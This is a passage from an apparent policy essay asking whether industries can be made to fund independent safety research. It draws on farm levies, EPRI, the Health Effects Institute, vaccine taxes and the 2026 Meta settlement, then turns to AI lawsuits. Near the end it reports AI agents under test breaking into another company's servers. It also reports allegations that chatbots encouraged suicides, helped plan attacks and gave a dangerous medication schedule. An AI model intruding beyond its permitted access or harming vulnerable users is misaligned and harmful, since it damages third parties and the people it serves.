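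According to AgriFutures Australia, one of the corporations, the government pays half of a corporation's eligible research spending, up to 0.5 percent of the value of the industry's output. For an industry that produces A$1 billion worth of goods a year, the cap is A$5 million. If its corporation spends A$8 million on eligible research, the government pays A$4 million. If it spends A$14 million, half would be A$7 million, but the government pays only A$5 million because of the cap.

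The Council of Rural RDCs' *Empowering Rural Industries* says the corporations manage about A$800 million a year, or more than US$500 million. In return, farmers get higher income. The agricultural innovation site growAG claims that every A$1 of research returns almost A$8 to farmers over ten years. The figure comes from people with an interest in the system, but farmers would have good reason to support the levies even if the true return were half as large.

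These levies count as compelled research funding, even if farmers asked for them. Nobody had to show that wheat or wool was dangerous, or threaten to sue, before they could be imposed. Both strong readings of the pessimistic argument are therefore false if taken literally. Anyone defending the argument has to limit it to research that could lead to restrictions on those who pay for it.

Farm levies fund little research beyond what benefits the industries that pay them. The Productivity Commission, the Australian government's economic advisory body, reviewed the levy system in 2011. Its report, *Rural Research and Development Corporations*, recommended that most of these corporations concentrate on research that directly benefits their own industries. A separate body would have handled broader rural research. According to the Australian Department of Agriculture, the government rejected the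 commission's advice to lower the cap on matching funds.

### The Electric Power Research Institute

In November 1965 a blackout hit much of the north-eastern United States and part of Canada. Utilities restored most of the power within 12 hours. But according to the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), leaders in Congress worried for years that such a critical industry had no unified planning or research.

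In 1971 Congress considered creating a federal agency to do electricity research (EPRI Journal, 2022). A Senate proposal would have imposed a research levy, taxing electricity to pay for a federally managed programme (EPRI, 1981). Public and private utilities instead proposed a private institute, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which began work in 1973. Its own magazine later described the founding as "spurred by the threat of congressional action" (EPRI Journal, 1978).

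By the end of 1981 the institute had 650 sponsors, which owned about 70 percent of the country's generating capacity. Its 1982 budget was $270 million, almost as much as the entire research fund from the flight attendants' tobacco settlement, before adjusting for inflation.

The utilities gained control of the research. Most were regulated monopolies that could usually recover such costs from their customers, so a modest federal tax would probably not have hurt their profits much, but it would have let federal officials decide what to study. The institute answered to the companies that funded it, although it had a division for energy analysis and the environment, and some of its findings could have supported stricter pollution rules.

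The cigarette makers had also set up their own research body under public pressure, in 1954. The utilities had more use for honest answers than the cigarette makers did, because better turbines and power lines were worth money to them. The utilities' institute was not compelled research funding, however, because membership was voluntary and the owners of about 30 percent of capacity did not pay. Senators got a large research programme just by proposing a levy, but it was not independent of the industry.

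### The Health Effects Institute

A 1977 amendment to the Clean Air Act required vehicle makers to test the health effects of their emissions. They had to test even for harm that nobody had yet observed, because the act also barred new pollution-control devices that would create an unreasonable risk to health.

The research that followed settled little. Greenbaum (2022), in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, calls it "dueling, defensive science", produced while the carmakers and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) were on poor terms. Both sides were frustrated by long arguments over health effects, according to *We have to reduce the exposure of people to diesel exhaust*, an India Environment Portal interview about the Health Effects Institute's work. The heads of the EPA and the car companies agreed to set up the institute as a joint body, and it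 opened in 1980.

The carmakers got evidence that their regulator would trust, at about half the cost of producing it. They also reduced the risk that the EPA would base expensive rules on studies they thought were weak. In return they gave up control of the findings, under rules that Greenbaum, the institute's president at the time, sets out in some detail:

- The EPA and the main industry sponsors must both accept the members of the board. The board then appoints the scientific committees without asking the sponsors.
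- One committee chooses studies by open competition. A different committee reviews the results and publishes a commentary on each.
- Sponsors can suggest priorities for the institute's five-year plans, but they have no part in selecting, overseeing or reviewing studies.
- The institute publishes negative as well as positive results and takes no position on policy.

The founding chairman, Archibald Cox, had some reputation for resisting pressure because President Nixon had fired him as Watergate special prosecutor. Six years later, GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986), a report by Congress's auditors, counted 24 vehicle and engine makers among the funders and 49 projects costing about $15 million. Officials on both sides considered the work credible and objective. The EPA rated at least 44 percent of it as highly relevant to current policy, which suggests that independence made the research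 somewhat less useful.

In the 1990s, the EPA justified new limits on fine particles in the air with studies that had linked them to earlier deaths, including one by Harvard researchers in six American cities. Industry groups questioned the results and demanded the data. The EPA, industry and Congress called for an independent reanalysis, and the institute commissioned one with full access to the data. In 2000 the reanalysis largely confirmed the original findings, which strengthened the case for rules that many of the institute's funders' industries had opposed.

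The institute still publishes results of this kind. Health Effects Institute (2025) describes a study led by Perry Hystad of Oregon State University, which found that national limits on tailpipe emissions probably helped prevent harm to newborns, while local measures against traffic congestion did little. Vehicle makers were thus helping to fund an organisation that produced evidence for regulating vehicles.

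So the institute passes the harder test, but two qualifications matter for an AI levy. First, carmakers fund it voluntarily. The legal duty to test gave them a reason to set it up, but no law sets how much they must pay. Second, the sums are small. Industry contributed $5.25 million in the year to June 2025, or about 33 cents for each of the roughly 16 million new vehicles sold in the United States annually.

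The balance between the sponsors can also shift. EPA grants for the main air pollution programme fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million that year, while industry contributions barely changed. The EPA had not withdrawn, since it also paid $5.1 million under contracts for energy research. But the institute's credibility depends partly on having two funders with opposing interests, and a government could weaken that credibility by cutting its own share.

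In 1980 the carmakers were under pressure from regulation, and no wave of lawsuits over exhaust was threatening their earnings, so the institute is good evidence against the pessimistic argument's liability condition. It is only suggestive evidence against the harm condition, because federal limits on exhaust were already more than ten years old. Officials clearly thought exhaust was dangerous, though they disagreed with the carmakers about how dangerous.

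### The vaccine excise tax

Vaccine makers also accepted a charge in return for protection from lawsuits. In the early 1980s, parents blamed the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough) for disabling their children. According to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011), families filed nine suits against the manufacturers between 1978 and 1981, and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market. The third, Lederle, estimated its possible liability at 200 times its annual sales.

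The manufacturers faced ruinous liability for an injury that scientists had not established, the reverse of tobacco's position between 1964 and 1994. Vaccines do occasionally injure people, but later research mostly failed to support the claim that this one caused lasting brain damage. KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026) says that sensational television programmes helped to create the alarm.

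In 1986 Congress created a compensation programme for vaccine injuries that does not require families to prove negligence. A tax on each dose funds it, and in exchange manufacturers got broad protection from lawsuits. The Supreme Court ruled six to two in 2011 that this protection covers all claims that a vaccine's side effects came from a defective design. Congress also gave gun makers protection from lawsuits in 2005, but did not require them to pay for it.

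The tax is now 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents, or $2.25 a dose for a vaccine against three diseases (Rizek, 2025, *Overview and Updates of the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)*). It raised $131 million in the 2025 fiscal year. From 1989 to the end of that year, the programme paid $4.89 billion in compensation, and its trust fund still held $4.66 billion.

None of the fund pays for safety research. The 1986 act required the health secretary to promote safer vaccines and research into their risks. But the tax code limits the money to compensation and the cost of running the programme, as *Establishing Ongoing Funding for Post-Authorization Vaccine Safety Science* (2024) explains. The paper, by the Institute for Vaccine Safety at Johns Hopkins University, argues that this defeats the clear intention of the act.

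Reformers have tried for 30 years to have vaccine taxes pay for safety research. In *Vaccine Safety* (1996), the National Vaccine Advisory Committee, a federal body, asked for an additional tax for this purpose of five cents per antigen, the part of a vaccine that provokes an immune response. If the tax had applied to the same units as the existing one, it would have raised about $9 million in 2025. In *Funding Postauthorization Vaccine-Safety Science* (2024), Salmon, Orenstein and colleagues proposed spending the fund's surplus on safety research instead. The fund took in $49 million more than it spent in the 2025 fiscal year, so this change would not have required a higher tax. A month after the paper was published, the Johns Hopkins institute said the proposal had no sponsors in Congress.

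A House bill of July 2026 would raise the tax to $2.20 a dose, but a legislation-tracking service's summary does not list research among the uses of the revenue (PRIA, *Vaccine Injury Compensation Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). In October, the health department announced its own plan to study vaccine injuries, including a clinic at the National Institutes of Health (Alvarado, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*, 2026). The trust fund cannot pay for that clinic under the current tax code.

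The vaccine tax supports the pessimistic argument about why industries pay, since manufacturers would have had little reason to accept the tax without the lawsuits. But it does not support the claim that lawsuits produce research money. As with asbestos, the negotiations were about compensating injured people and provided no money for research. That was a missed opportunity, because a company with legal protection has less to fear from studies of its product's risks than a company that expects those studies to be used against it in court.

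### Small, self-serving or late

A defender of the pessimistic argument can reply that such funds are too small to matter, serve the companies paying for them, or followed earlier disasters.

| Case | Does the law require payment? | Is the money reserved for research? | Could the findings restrict the payer? | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug review fees | Yes | No, mainly for reviewing drugs | Safety monitoring could | More than $1 billion a year |
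| Australian farm levies | Yes | Yes | Rarely | About A$800 million a year, including public money |
| Electric Power Research Institute | No | Yes | Sometimes, but the payers were in control | $270 million in 1982 |
| Health Effects Institute | No, though a legal duty to test led to it | Yes | Yes | $5.25 million from industry in 2024–25 |
| Vaccine excise tax | Yes | No, for compensation | It funds no research | $131 million in 2025 |

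The complaint that these programs are small is wrong in general, since farm levies and the electricity institute have raised far more per year than any tobacco settlement reserved for research. It is right about the Health Effects Institute, the clearest case of research that may restrict the payer. Industry contributes about a fifth as much there as California's tobacco tax gave research in 1990–91. One case cannot establish a pattern, but this one matches what the weak readings predict.

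Earlier disasters don't explain enough of this funding to support the view that serious harm must come first. The farm levies followed no disaster. The 1965 blackout did lead to the electricity institute, but it was a brief loss of service, with a death toll nowhere near that of smoking. If 12 hours without power counts as serious harm, the harm condition is so easy to meet that it gives no reason to think an AI levy is unachievable.

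The objection that the research serves the payer is much stronger. It rules out the farm levies and most of the electricity research as models for AI safety, and the drug fees were never mainly for research. But none of these five cases refutes the narrower claim that, without prior evidence of serious harm, no law has made an industry fund independent research that could lead to restrictions on it. The Health Effects Institute comes closest, but its sponsors can stop paying. The equivalent claim about lawsuits is false, because California's 1988 tax paid for research that cigarette makers had good reason to fear.

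The exchange view also depends on legislatures. Drug companies paid for a service that only the government could provide. Utilities and carmakers cooperated after Congress had proposed a tax or imposed a legal duty, so a credible threat of legislation supplied some of the pressure that lawsuits put on tobacco companies. An American AI company generally doesn't need a federal agency's approval to release a model, so the government generally can't offer faster approval in return for research funding.

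AI companies could instead pay in return for legal protection, as some have already offered to do. The vaccine tax shows the risk of that trade. Vaccine manufacturers have had their protection since the 1980s, but researchers are still seeking a law that would give them a share of the money. A similar bargain over AI would need to include the research share, and rules that prevent the companies from influencing the findings, in the same law as the protection.

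## The Meta settlement of 2026: a research foundation while the science was disputed

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, settled with most American states in August 2026 over an injury that scientists were still debating. The settlement provides for an independent foundation to study teenagers' well-being. Vaccine makers were also sued over a disputed injury in the 1980s, but the bargain that ended those suits paid for no research. The Meta case is evidence about how much proof of harm it takes before a company accepts outside research that could hurt it.

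### From leaked studies to a federal trial

In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* began reporting on internal Facebook documents copied by Frances Haugen, a former product manager at the company. According to Net Influencer, one finding was that "teens blame Instagram for increases in the rate of anxiety and depression." Two months later a bipartisan group of state attorneys general announced an investigation into Instagram's effects on young people.

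A coalition of states sued Meta in federal court on 24 October 2023. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), which both sides signed, names 29 states as plaintiffs. They accused Meta of breaking state laws against unfair and deceptive practices, and of collecting data from children under 13 in breach of a federal privacy law. According to a court order on FindLaw, the deception claims were that Meta released features it knew were harmful to young users and concealed that knowledge from the public. Meta replied that its conduct had always been reasonable and lawful.

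Other plaintiffs reached juries first. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded about $6 million to a 20-year-old woman. New Mexico won its $375 million penalty the same month. In May Meta settled with a Kentucky school district a month before trial, according to Fortune's *A school district’s lawsuit against Meta for mental health costs* (2026). The district had wanted more than $60 million and a 15-year mental health programme. In early August a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay for a $567 million fund to reduce harm to young people, bringing the state's total judgment to nearly $1 billion, according to EPIC, a privacy group.

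The coalition's own trial opened in Oakland on 18 August, with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey going first. It was expected to last until October, but Meta settled on 26 August. According to PPC Land, the judge signed the settlement the same day as a consent judgment, which a court can enforce.

The size of the possible penalties explains the haste better than the earlier verdicts do. Fortune (2026) reports that the states argued for penalties of up to hundreds of billions of dollars. Totals can get that high because consumer protection laws often set a penalty for each violation, up to $2,500 in California. If a court counted one violation for each of two million young Californians, the penalty could reach $5 billion in that state alone, whether or not Instagram had made any of them ill.

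Penalties for deception depend mostly on how many people a company misled and how often, unlike the damages in the tobacco suits. The states could therefore make D in the bargaining formula very large without first establishing what social media does to teenagers.

### What Meta agreed to pay and change

Meta agreed to pay the states up to $17.1 billion over ten years, about $12 billion of it guaranteed, and admitted no wrongdoing. Even before counting legal fees, paying $12 billion would be worthwhile to avoid a 6 percent chance of losing $200 billion, so Meta did not need to think it would probably lose in order to settle. A technology law scholar writing in Fortune describes the settlement as in effect a 1 percent tax. That is about right as a share of revenue, since Meta took in roughly $200 billion in 2025 and would pay at most $1.7 billion a year.

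Meta owes the other $5 billion or so only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap come under equivalent restrictions and take on comparable payments (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). The restrictions could come from a settlement, a state or federal law, or verified voluntary compliance. Meta's statement, which IAPP quotes, mentions only YouTube and TikTok and ties half of the conditional money to each.

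According to *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), Meta must give users under 18 a default limit of two hours a day on its apps and a block from midnight to 6 am, which only a parent can lift. If other platforms accept similar terms, the limit falls to one hour and the block runs from 10 pm to 7 am. Meta must also hide the number of likes from teenagers, improve its checks on users' ages and stop making misleading statements about safety.

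These conditions resemble the clauses that protected cigarette makers from cheaper competitors. A platform that limits teenagers to an hour a day loses some of them to platforms that don't, so Meta gains if its competitors have to follow the same rules. On the day it settled, Meta published an open letter urging TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same rules. Clay Calvert, writing for AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, thinks Google and TikTok must now choose between paying about $5.3 billion and fighting the states in court. The settlement partly fits the view that companies pay when they get something in return, though Meta asked for a common standard only after the trial had begun.

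The guaranteed money is mainly for purposes other than research. Hughes (2026), in *Meta settlement to fund states' consumer protection efforts*, reports that most of it will go to the states' consumer protection funds. Terry College of Business' *Will Meta’s mega-settlement change social media?* describes terms that vary widely between states. Some require at least half the money to go to purposes such as crisis lines and youth mental health, while others let the attorney general spend it on anything lawful. California's share, between $1.5 billion and $2.1 billion, is for preventing or treating harm to young people connected with social media, but the legislature and governor will decide how to spend much of it. States could choose to fund research, though few did so after the tobacco settlement.

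### The research foundation

Meta says in its statement that the settlement will "establish an independent social media research foundation" and that the company will "share consented user data" with it for research on teenagers' well-being. Scientific American also lists a foundation among the results of the settlement.

In its description of the foundation, Meta promises data but names no sum of money. The description leaves open who will choose the foundation's board, how long Meta must keep supplying data, and whether researchers may publish without Meta's consent. The states gave the foundation little prominence. Neither California's announcement nor the joint motion's summary of the main terms mentions it, though the summary covers time limits, age checks, parental tools and payments.

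The kind of precedent the settlement sets depends on the missing details. If it reserves a fixed sum for the foundation, it is compelled research funding. If it requires only data, Meta has accepted compelled access, which helps researchers but doesn't fund them. The tobacco foundation of 1998 was an intermediate case, because it received fixed payments but no sum was reserved for research.

Access to Meta's data may still be more useful to researchers than money, because nobody outside Meta can see what Instagram shows a particular teenager. In May 2023, the US Surgeon General asked technology companies to share their data with independent researchers, according to *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy*, a 2023 paper from Harvard's Shorenstein Center.

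Meta had already begun doing this voluntarily. Meta's *Other research tools and data catalogue* describes a pilot with the Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes transparent research, in which selected researchers study Instagram data from people who agree to take part. Meta does not choose the researchers or comment on their questions, and reviewers assess each study's plan at an early stage. If the new foundation works the same way, the settlement will mainly prevent Meta from ending the arrangement when it likes.

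Data from volunteers will make Instagram look safer than it is if distressed teenagers, or the parents of heavy users, refuse to take part more often than others. Such data also show only what people happened to do. Meta can change a feature for a random group of users and compare them with everyone else, which is a much better way to find causes. A foundation that receives activity logs but not the results of these experiments will know less than Meta does.

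Meta also has reason to keep the foundation weak, because any study that finds harm could help the plaintiffs who are still suing. The settlement ends the states' claims but not those of individuals and school districts. In May 2026, more than 3,300 addiction suits were pending in California's state courts and another 2,400 cases, including the states' own, in federal court there.

The settlement separately provides for an independent auditor, who can examine raw data and internal messages to check that Meta is complying. Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general's offices must agree on the auditor, whose term is five years, according to Fortune (2026). New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Fortune that the deal is weaker than what his own state won. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit founded by people who had worked on safety at technology companies,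 told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. If so, the audits will add far less to public knowledge than the tobacco companies' online archive did.

### The evidence on teenagers' mental health

Depression among American teenagers rose sharply in the 2010s, as smartphones and social media spread. Researchers dispute how much of the rise, if any, social media caused.

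Some of the best evidence of harm comes from Facebook's early expansion, when it opened to one group of American colleges after another between 2004 and 2006. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared students' answers to a national health survey before and after Facebook reached their college, using colleges that did not yet have it as controls. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about a fifth of the estimated effect of losing a job. Because Facebook reached colleges at different times, a general trend is unlikely to explain the decline. However, the subjects were college students using a site without its modern features, so the result may not apply to 13-year-olds on Instagram.

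Experiments on adults have found effects of similar size. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a random group of American Facebook users to leave the site for four weeks in 2018. Their 2020 paper, *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, reports that leaving improved well-being by about 0.09 standard deviations. The participants knew whether they had quit, so some may have felt better because they expected to.

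Kira Riehm and colleagues (2019) followed 6,595 Americans who were aged 12 to 15 at the start. Those who spent three to six hours a day on social media had about 1.6 times the relative risk of later reporting symptoms such as depression and anxiety, compared with those who used none. The researchers adjusted for earlier mental health problems, but teenagers whose lives were getting worse for other reasons may have spent more time on social media.

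Sceptics have large studies too. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of 355,358 adolescents in the United States and Britain. Screen use and well-being can be measured in many defensible ways, so they tested thousands of combinations. Digital technology use was negatively associated with well-being but explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation, and eating potatoes had nearly as strong a negative association.

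In 2024 the psychologist Christopher Ferguson combined 27 experiments in which people reduced or changed their use of social media. The average effect was 0.088 standard deviations, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch, who think social media is a major cause of the rise in depression, replied that the analysis mixed very short experiments with longer ones. People who give up a habit for a day may feel worse at first, and the longer experiments showed clearer benefits. The average also gave no special weight to teenagers, on whom there were few experiments.

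The two sides' estimates are fairly close. An association that explains 0.4 percent of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06, so one standard deviation more technology use goes with well-being about 0.06 standard deviations lower. That is close to Braghieri and colleagues' 0.085. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the link is causal and whether an effect of that size matters.

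A small average effect can still involve many people. Suppose that 20 percent of teenagers are above some threshold for poor mental health, and that social media worsens every teenager's score by 0.085 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the share above the threshold rises to about 22.5 percent. Among 20 million American teenagers, that is roughly 500,000 more. But this multiplies the risk by only about 1.1, while smoking multiplied the risk of lung cancer by about 14 in Doll and Hill's research. An effect that small is much harder to separate from family trouble, school pressure and everything else that affects teenagers' moods.

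Official bodies had not attributed the rise to social media when the states sued. The Surgeon General's advisory of May 2023 said there was not enough evidence to conclude that social media was safe for children, a much weaker statement than the 1964 finding on smoking. In December 2023, after the suit, a committee of the National Academies of Sciences reviewed the research and concluded that it did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the population. Meta's *Beyond the Headlines* (2026) relied on this kind of uncertainty, arguing that blaming a single factor ignores stresses such as academic pressure, money problems and substance abuse.

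### What the internal documents added

Haugen's disclosure contained 19 internal studies on young people, according to *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023). The most famous result came from a company slide stating that 32 percent of teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse when they already felt bad about their bodies. This was weaker evidence than the published research because the company asked only girls who reported body image problems, relied on their own explanations of their feelings, and had no comparison group.

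The lawsuits later made a stronger study public. In November 2025 Reuters reported on a court filing by school districts about a 2020 Meta project code-named Mercury. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The filing alleged that Meta then ended the project without publishing the results, and that one employee compared keeping them secret to the tobacco industry's behaviour. Meta replied that the study was flawed because the people who expected to feel better without Facebook did feel better.

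Meta's objection is reasonable, and it also applies to Allcott and colleagues' experiment. Because that experiment was already public, Meta's study added little to what scientists knew about cause and effect. But it was evidence that Meta had a worrying result of its own while it was telling parents and Congress that its products were safe. EPIC notes that the states relied heavily on internal research and messages obtained through discovery. In a statement to News From The States, Washington DC's attorney general, Brian Schwalb, accused Meta of lying when "its own internal research confirmed the platforms were addictive and harmful."

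"Confirmed" is too strong a word for the results of surveys and a one-week experiment. But a deception case does not require proof that strong, since a company can mislead people about a risk that later turns out to be small. Meta complained that the plaintiffs' lawyers had quoted its documents selectively. That is possible, but because Meta settled, no jury in the states' case would decide whether they had.

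Meta's internal research did not support every remedy in the settlement. In Project Daisy, Meta tested hiding the number of likes on posts. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that employees had told Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that the change had not affected overall measures of well-being. The states' 2026 settlement nevertheless requires Meta to hide likes from teenagers. This may help some of them, and the test may have missed the effect. A research foundation with good access could find out which of the new restrictions work.

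### The intervals compared with tobacco

| Interval before the national settlement | Tobacco | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Since large studies first reported a link | 48 years (1950 to 1998) | 9 years (2017 to 2026) |
| Since an official finding that the product caused widespread disease | 34 years (1964 to 1998) | No such finding in the 2023 official reviews |
| Since damaging internal papers became public | About 4½ years (spring 1994 to November 1998) | About 5 years (September 2021 to August 2026) |
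| Since the main state suit began | 4½ years (May 1994 to November 1998) | 2 years and 10 months (October 2023 to August 2026) |

The 2017 date is debatable. That year Jean Twenge and colleagues published an analysis of surveys of more than 500,000 American teenagers, which linked more screen time, including time on social media, to more symptoms of depression. The analysis showed an association at one point in time, which is far weaker evidence than the 1950 cancer studies provided. Someone who requires evidence as strong as Doll and Hill's could fairly say that the interval had not begun when Meta settled.

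For tobacco, the table counts from Mississippi's suit, the first by any state. Arkansas had sued Meta separately in March 2023, and counting from then would add seven months to Meta's interval, but Meta would still have settled about a year faster than the cigarette companies. The attorneys general could copy the tobacco and opioid cases, and the jury verdicts in March had already shown that Meta could lose.

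The two industries took about the same time to settle after the leaks, even though the evidence of harm was four decades older for tobacco than for social media. This suggests that proof of what a company knew may affect the timing more than proof of what its product does, though two cases can't establish a rule.

### How much proof was enough

The settlement supports the liability condition. Meta was already sharing some data voluntarily, but it accepted a binding obligation only when it faced penalties that threatened several years of earnings. The pressure may not have come only from the courts, since James Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, told Bansal and Hendrix that Meta settled because of the trial evidence and "pending legislation in California". A case in which payment followed a lawsuit also cannot show that payment requires one, and California's cigarette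 tax already disproves the strong version of that claim. The Meta settlement adds an example for the weak version in a new industry, with American technology companies as the defendants.

The settlement is more of a problem for the harm condition. Tobacco met that condition in 1964 with an official finding of widespread injury, and by that standard Meta probably settled too early. A defender of the pessimistic argument can fairly reply that there was still plenty of evidence of serious harm. Two juries had ruled against Meta, parents had testified about children who killed themselves, and several respectable studies pointed to some effect. The claim that money never comes before any evidence of serious harm therefore survives, but the defender has to give up the demand for settled proof. If contested studies, individual tragedies and embarrassing documents are enough, an industry can meet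 the harm condition long before scientists agree about the harm.

The case cannot refute even the demanding version of the harm condition unless money is reserved for the foundation. Otherwise, it shows that a company will pay $12 billion and open some of its data while the science is unsettled, but not whether it will pay for research.

Relying on internal documents may also discourage research. Meta's critics could prove what it knew because its employees had studied the question and recorded their findings. Other companies may conclude that it is safer not to do such studies. Meta's lawyers would have had an easier case if nobody had run the Mercury study, and when a company stops doing such work, outsiders have less evidence of harm and deceit. Research required by law and directed by people outside the company would not depend on the company's willingness to do it.

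## What AI companies are being sued for, and what a safety levy would study

By mid-November 2026, four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, ten states were suing the company. No state sued a tobacco company until 44 years after the first large studies linked smoking to lung cancer. AI companies are in court much sooner, but mostly over injuries that a safety levy would fund little research on. In the typical case, a chatbot allegedly encouraged a teenager or a vulnerable adult to do something dangerous. Advocates of a levy mainly want research on larger risks, such as AI systems escaping their developers' control, major cyberattacks, and AI helping people who are trying to make biological weapons.

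Hardly any lawsuits concerned those risks until the summer of 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers, and by November California had sued over the break-in.

### From one family's suit to ten states

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversation with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users create and talk to fictional characters. Garcia sued Character.AI and Google for negligence and dangerous design. Law Street Media's *A New Wave of Litigation Over AI Chatbots* reports that both companies agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and similar cases in other states. They promised new safety features for users under 18 and did not disclose whether they paid anything.

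Kentucky became the first state to sue a chatbot company when it sued Character.AI the day after the judge's settlement order. It wants an injunction, civil penalties and the company's profits. *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), by lawyers at O'Melveny, notes that Kentucky's outside law firm helped lead the opioid and social media cases.

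Florida sued OpenAI in June. Its *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot encouraged suicides and helped people plan mass shootings. The state also wants to hold Sam Altman, the chief executive, personally liable. Eight more states sued OpenAI on a single day in October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that these states share the same lawyers, that their complaints contain large identical passages, and that many of their claims resemble those against Meta.

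| Case | Filed | Main claims | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia and other families against Character.AI | From 2024 | Negligence, dangerous design | Settled in January 2026, payments undisclosed |
| Kentucky against Character.AI | January 2026 | Deception, breach of privacy | Company bankrupt since October |
| Private suits against OpenAI | From 2025 | Wrongful death, mental and physical injury | More than 20 by June, many of them coordinated in California |
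| Florida against OpenAI and Altman | June 2026 | Deception, defective product, negligence, public nuisance | Pending |
| Eight states against OpenAI | October 2026 | Deception, misuse of children's data | Pending |
| Four non-profits against five AI developers | November 2026 | Unfair business practices in testing AI agents | Pending |
| California against OpenAI | November 2026 | Unfair business practices, public nuisance | Pending |

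The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also began an inquiry in September 2025 into the effects of seven companies' chatbots on children. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, and Axios reported that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Any federal penalty would probably go to the Treasury, as Facebook's did in 2019.

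As of early December 2026, no AI company is known to have lost one of these cases at trial, and no published settlement term sets aside money for research.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

Under strict product liability, an injured person can win by proving that a product was defective, without proving that its maker was careless. The rule generally doesn't cover services, or ideas in a book or film. AI companies would therefore prefer courts to treat a chatbot as a service or a form of expression.

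In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. She treated Character.AI as a product for claims about the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Her ruling doesn't bind other judges, and the parties settled before an appeals court could review it. Florida's suit against OpenAI raises the question of whether a chatbot is a product in state court. Two of its ten counts are for product liability, which The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* describes as the most consequential part of the case.

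Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, has protected social media companies for decades by preventing courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. A chatbot composes its own replies, so the company has no other author to blame. Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, the members of Congress who wrote the law, have said it doesn't cover generative AI. The Next Web reports that courts have rejected the defence for chatbots. A company could still argue that its model was only repeating what a website or the user had written, but that argument is weak when a chatbot has been giving someone personal advice for months.

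Free speech is probably the companies' better defence, but it is still in dispute. In a federal suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the widow of one victim says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. According to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, she has asked the court to reject OpenAI's First Amendment defence.

These defences matter much less when an AI agent breaks into a server, because an intrusion is conduct rather than publishing and the victim may never have used the company's products. An AI developer might have fewer legal defences after a cyberattack by its own agents than after a suicide. In most such cases, the plaintiff would still have to prove that the company was careless.

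### Proving that a chatbot caused a death

Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the chain of causation between someone else's earlier wrong and the death. They make exceptions, for instance when a hospital had a duty to protect a patient or when the defendant could have foreseen the death. Plaintiffs in the chatbot cases are trying to fit their claims within those exceptions.

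The plaintiffs' main evidence is the record of the conversations, which often shows what a chatbot wrote and when. Smokers' families could not show a jury what each cigarette had done. Kentucky says a child mentioned an intention to die more than 50 times, and the service neither alerted the parents nor directed the child to professional help. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine say ChatGPT validated their son's suicidal thoughts and helped him draft notes.

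The same records can help the defence. OpenAI responded to the Raine family's lawsuit by saying that Adam had been at risk for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had told him to seek help more than 100 times. A jury would have to decide whether he would have died even if he had never used ChatGPT, which transcripts can't prove either way.

Causation is harder to prove when another person does the killing. In the Florida State case, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Medical advice may be easier to connect to an injury. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a claim by a woman's parents that the chatbot designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive. Doctors can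 assess whether the schedule was dangerous and whether she died of a seizure.

A few dozen lawsuits can't show whether chatbots raise the suicide rate. OpenAI had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025. At the worldwide suicide rate of about 9 per 100,000 a year, roughly 72,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect, and some of those people would have discussed suicide with it. OpenAI estimated at the time that 0.15 percent of its weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. To find out whether those conversations help or harm users on average, researchers would need the company's data and controlled studies like those that established the link between smoking and lung cancer.

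State attorneys general can avoid much of this difficulty by suing over deception, as they did against Meta.

### How far AI meets the two conditions

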